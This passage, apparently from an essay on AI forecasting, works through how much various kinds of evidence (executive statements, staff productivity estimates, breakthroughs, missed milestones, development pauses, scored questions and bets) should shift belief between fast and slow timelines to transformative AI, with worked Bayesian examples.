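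Executives' statements are also weak evidence. A chief executive who is raising money will probably predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming. If the chance of such a prediction is 90% when the short forecast is right and 80% when the longer one is, hearing it should raise a forecaster's probability for the short forecast only from 20% to 22%. Statements that could hurt the company deserve more weight. A false claim in a share prospectus can lead to lawsuits, and an admission that progress has slowed could lower the share price.

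Staff at AI companies use models that nobody else has seen, so their estimates of their own productivity contain some inside information. The level of these estimates is unreliable, and the trend is too if the bias grows over time. It probably does, because AI is becoming able to do more of the low-value extra tasks that METR (2026) noted can inflate such estimates. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, which comes closer to measuring the agents' value. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, though they didn't have to give it up.

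A single striking demonstration can be evidence, especially if forecasters had called it very unlikely in advance. The main difficulty is that people hear only about the successes. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough in any given field during a year is 15% on the short view and 5% on the longer one. A breakthrough in a field the forecaster named beforehand is then three times as likely on the short view. But if she was watching 20 independent fields, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 96% on the short view and 64% on the longer one, which makes it only 1.5 times as likely. A breakthrough in mathematics is also weaker evidence of AI's ability to run a company's research than of its ability in mathematics.

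### If the milestone doesn't arrive

Suppose a forecaster believes equally in a fast model, which gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and a slow model, which gives it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, her belief in the fast model should be

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%

She can begin this update before 2029. Suppose the fast model gives a 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and the slow model gives 4%. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, her belief in the fast model should already be down to 40%.

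How much a year without the predicted events weakens a forecast depends on how probable the forecast said they were. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post about the scenario, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Suppose a reader has equal confidence in a forecaster who gave 20% to events moving that fast and a rival who gave 2%. If 2027 passed without those events, the reader's confidence would shift only slightly, to 45% and 55%. The forecast from November 2026 would be weakened much more. If "likely" means a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027, and the rival again gave 2%, a year without one would lower the reader's confidence in that forecast from 50% to 29%.

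Slower progress than a forecaster expected can weaken an early forecast before its deadline passes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite plausible. Steady progress can also make very late dates less likely. The author acknowledged a reasonable case that the year's steady trend made automation by 2033 more likely, but thought the downward updates outweighed it.

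The same post said AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. The four-month trend, extrapolated from Mythos Preview, now reaches that level in January 2028. The 2025 update may still have been justified by the evidence available at the time, even if it moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

A deliberate pause would make non-arrival weaker evidence against the fast model, because it makes non-arrival more likely whichever model is right. Suppose a pause halves both models' chances of arrival by the end of 2028, to 30% and 5%. Non-arrival then lowers the forecaster's belief in the fast model from 50% to 42%, rather than to 31%. If development stopped completely at the start of 2027, she would learn nothing from non-arrival about which model was right.

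The pause may itself be evidence for the fast model, because companies and governments are more likely to stop development if AI is close to doing something dangerous. If a long pause is twice as likely under the fast model, the pause and the non-arrival of transformative AI together raise belief in that model to 60%. A pause that legislators impose because of job losses or electricity prices would be weaker evidence for it.

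Supporters of a short timeline could use any pause in development to excuse a missed deadline, so they should say in advance which pauses would count. One rule would be to count only halts of at least six months at two of the three leading developers, and to extend the deadline for any shorter halt by its length. Under that rule, OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 would extend a deadline by at most two weeks.

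### Committing in advance

Short-range questions with public scoring test forecasters fastest. Suppose two forecasters answer a series of independent yes-or-no questions, one always giving 70% and the other 30%. If the true chance is 70%, it takes about nine questions on average for the results to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Related questions provide less evidence, so nine questions about coding benchmarks would not be enough. The forecasters also need to disagree on the questions, since they score about the same when both give 90%.

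A forecast written in advance can test reasoning that a short question leaves out. For example, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that doubling times will return to seven months because the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning will end. If doubling times do return to seven months while reinforcement learning is still a small part of the budget, the prediction will have been correct but not for the reason given. A forecaster should keep all such predictions in one dated list, because otherwise readers will mostly hear about the successes.

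Bets make forecasters pay for being wrong, but a bet on transformative AI is hard to design. If AI makes everyone rich, winning $1,000 means little, and if it kills everyone or destroys the financial system, nobody can collect. An ordinary bet therefore offers almost nothing to someone who expects either outcome soon.

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose he gives the believer $1,000 now, and she repays $2,000 at the end of 2029 if AGI has not arrived. If she could otherwise borrow at 8% a year, the $1,000 is worth about $1,260 by then, so the bet favours her only if she puts the chance of AGI by that date above 37%. She should refuse the bet if her estimate is 32%, as in the earlier sample forecast.

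That calculation assumes she would still have to repay a bank after AGI. If she expects AGI to make debts meaningless, the bank loan is better, because she repays $1,260 instead of $2,000 in the only case where repayment matters. One person who publicly offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines replied that a believer should take cheap bank loans until another is no longer worth it, and then take the bet as well. He accepted that the offer wouldn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI. Such a bet also requires trust, since she may have spent the money by 2029. Escrow would protect him, but it would prevent her from spending the money while it was still useful.

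Defining the terms of a bet on transformative AI causes as much trouble as arranging payment. During negotiations over a proposed bet on AI taking over half of knowledge-work jobs, one side wanted a clear definition of knowledge work and wanted new kinds of jobs created by 2030 to count. Betting on an earlier and narrower event, such as whether the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research requests reaches two hours by the end of 2027, would avoid most of these problems. Money should still be worth having then, but winning would show only that the bettor was right about one step of the argument.
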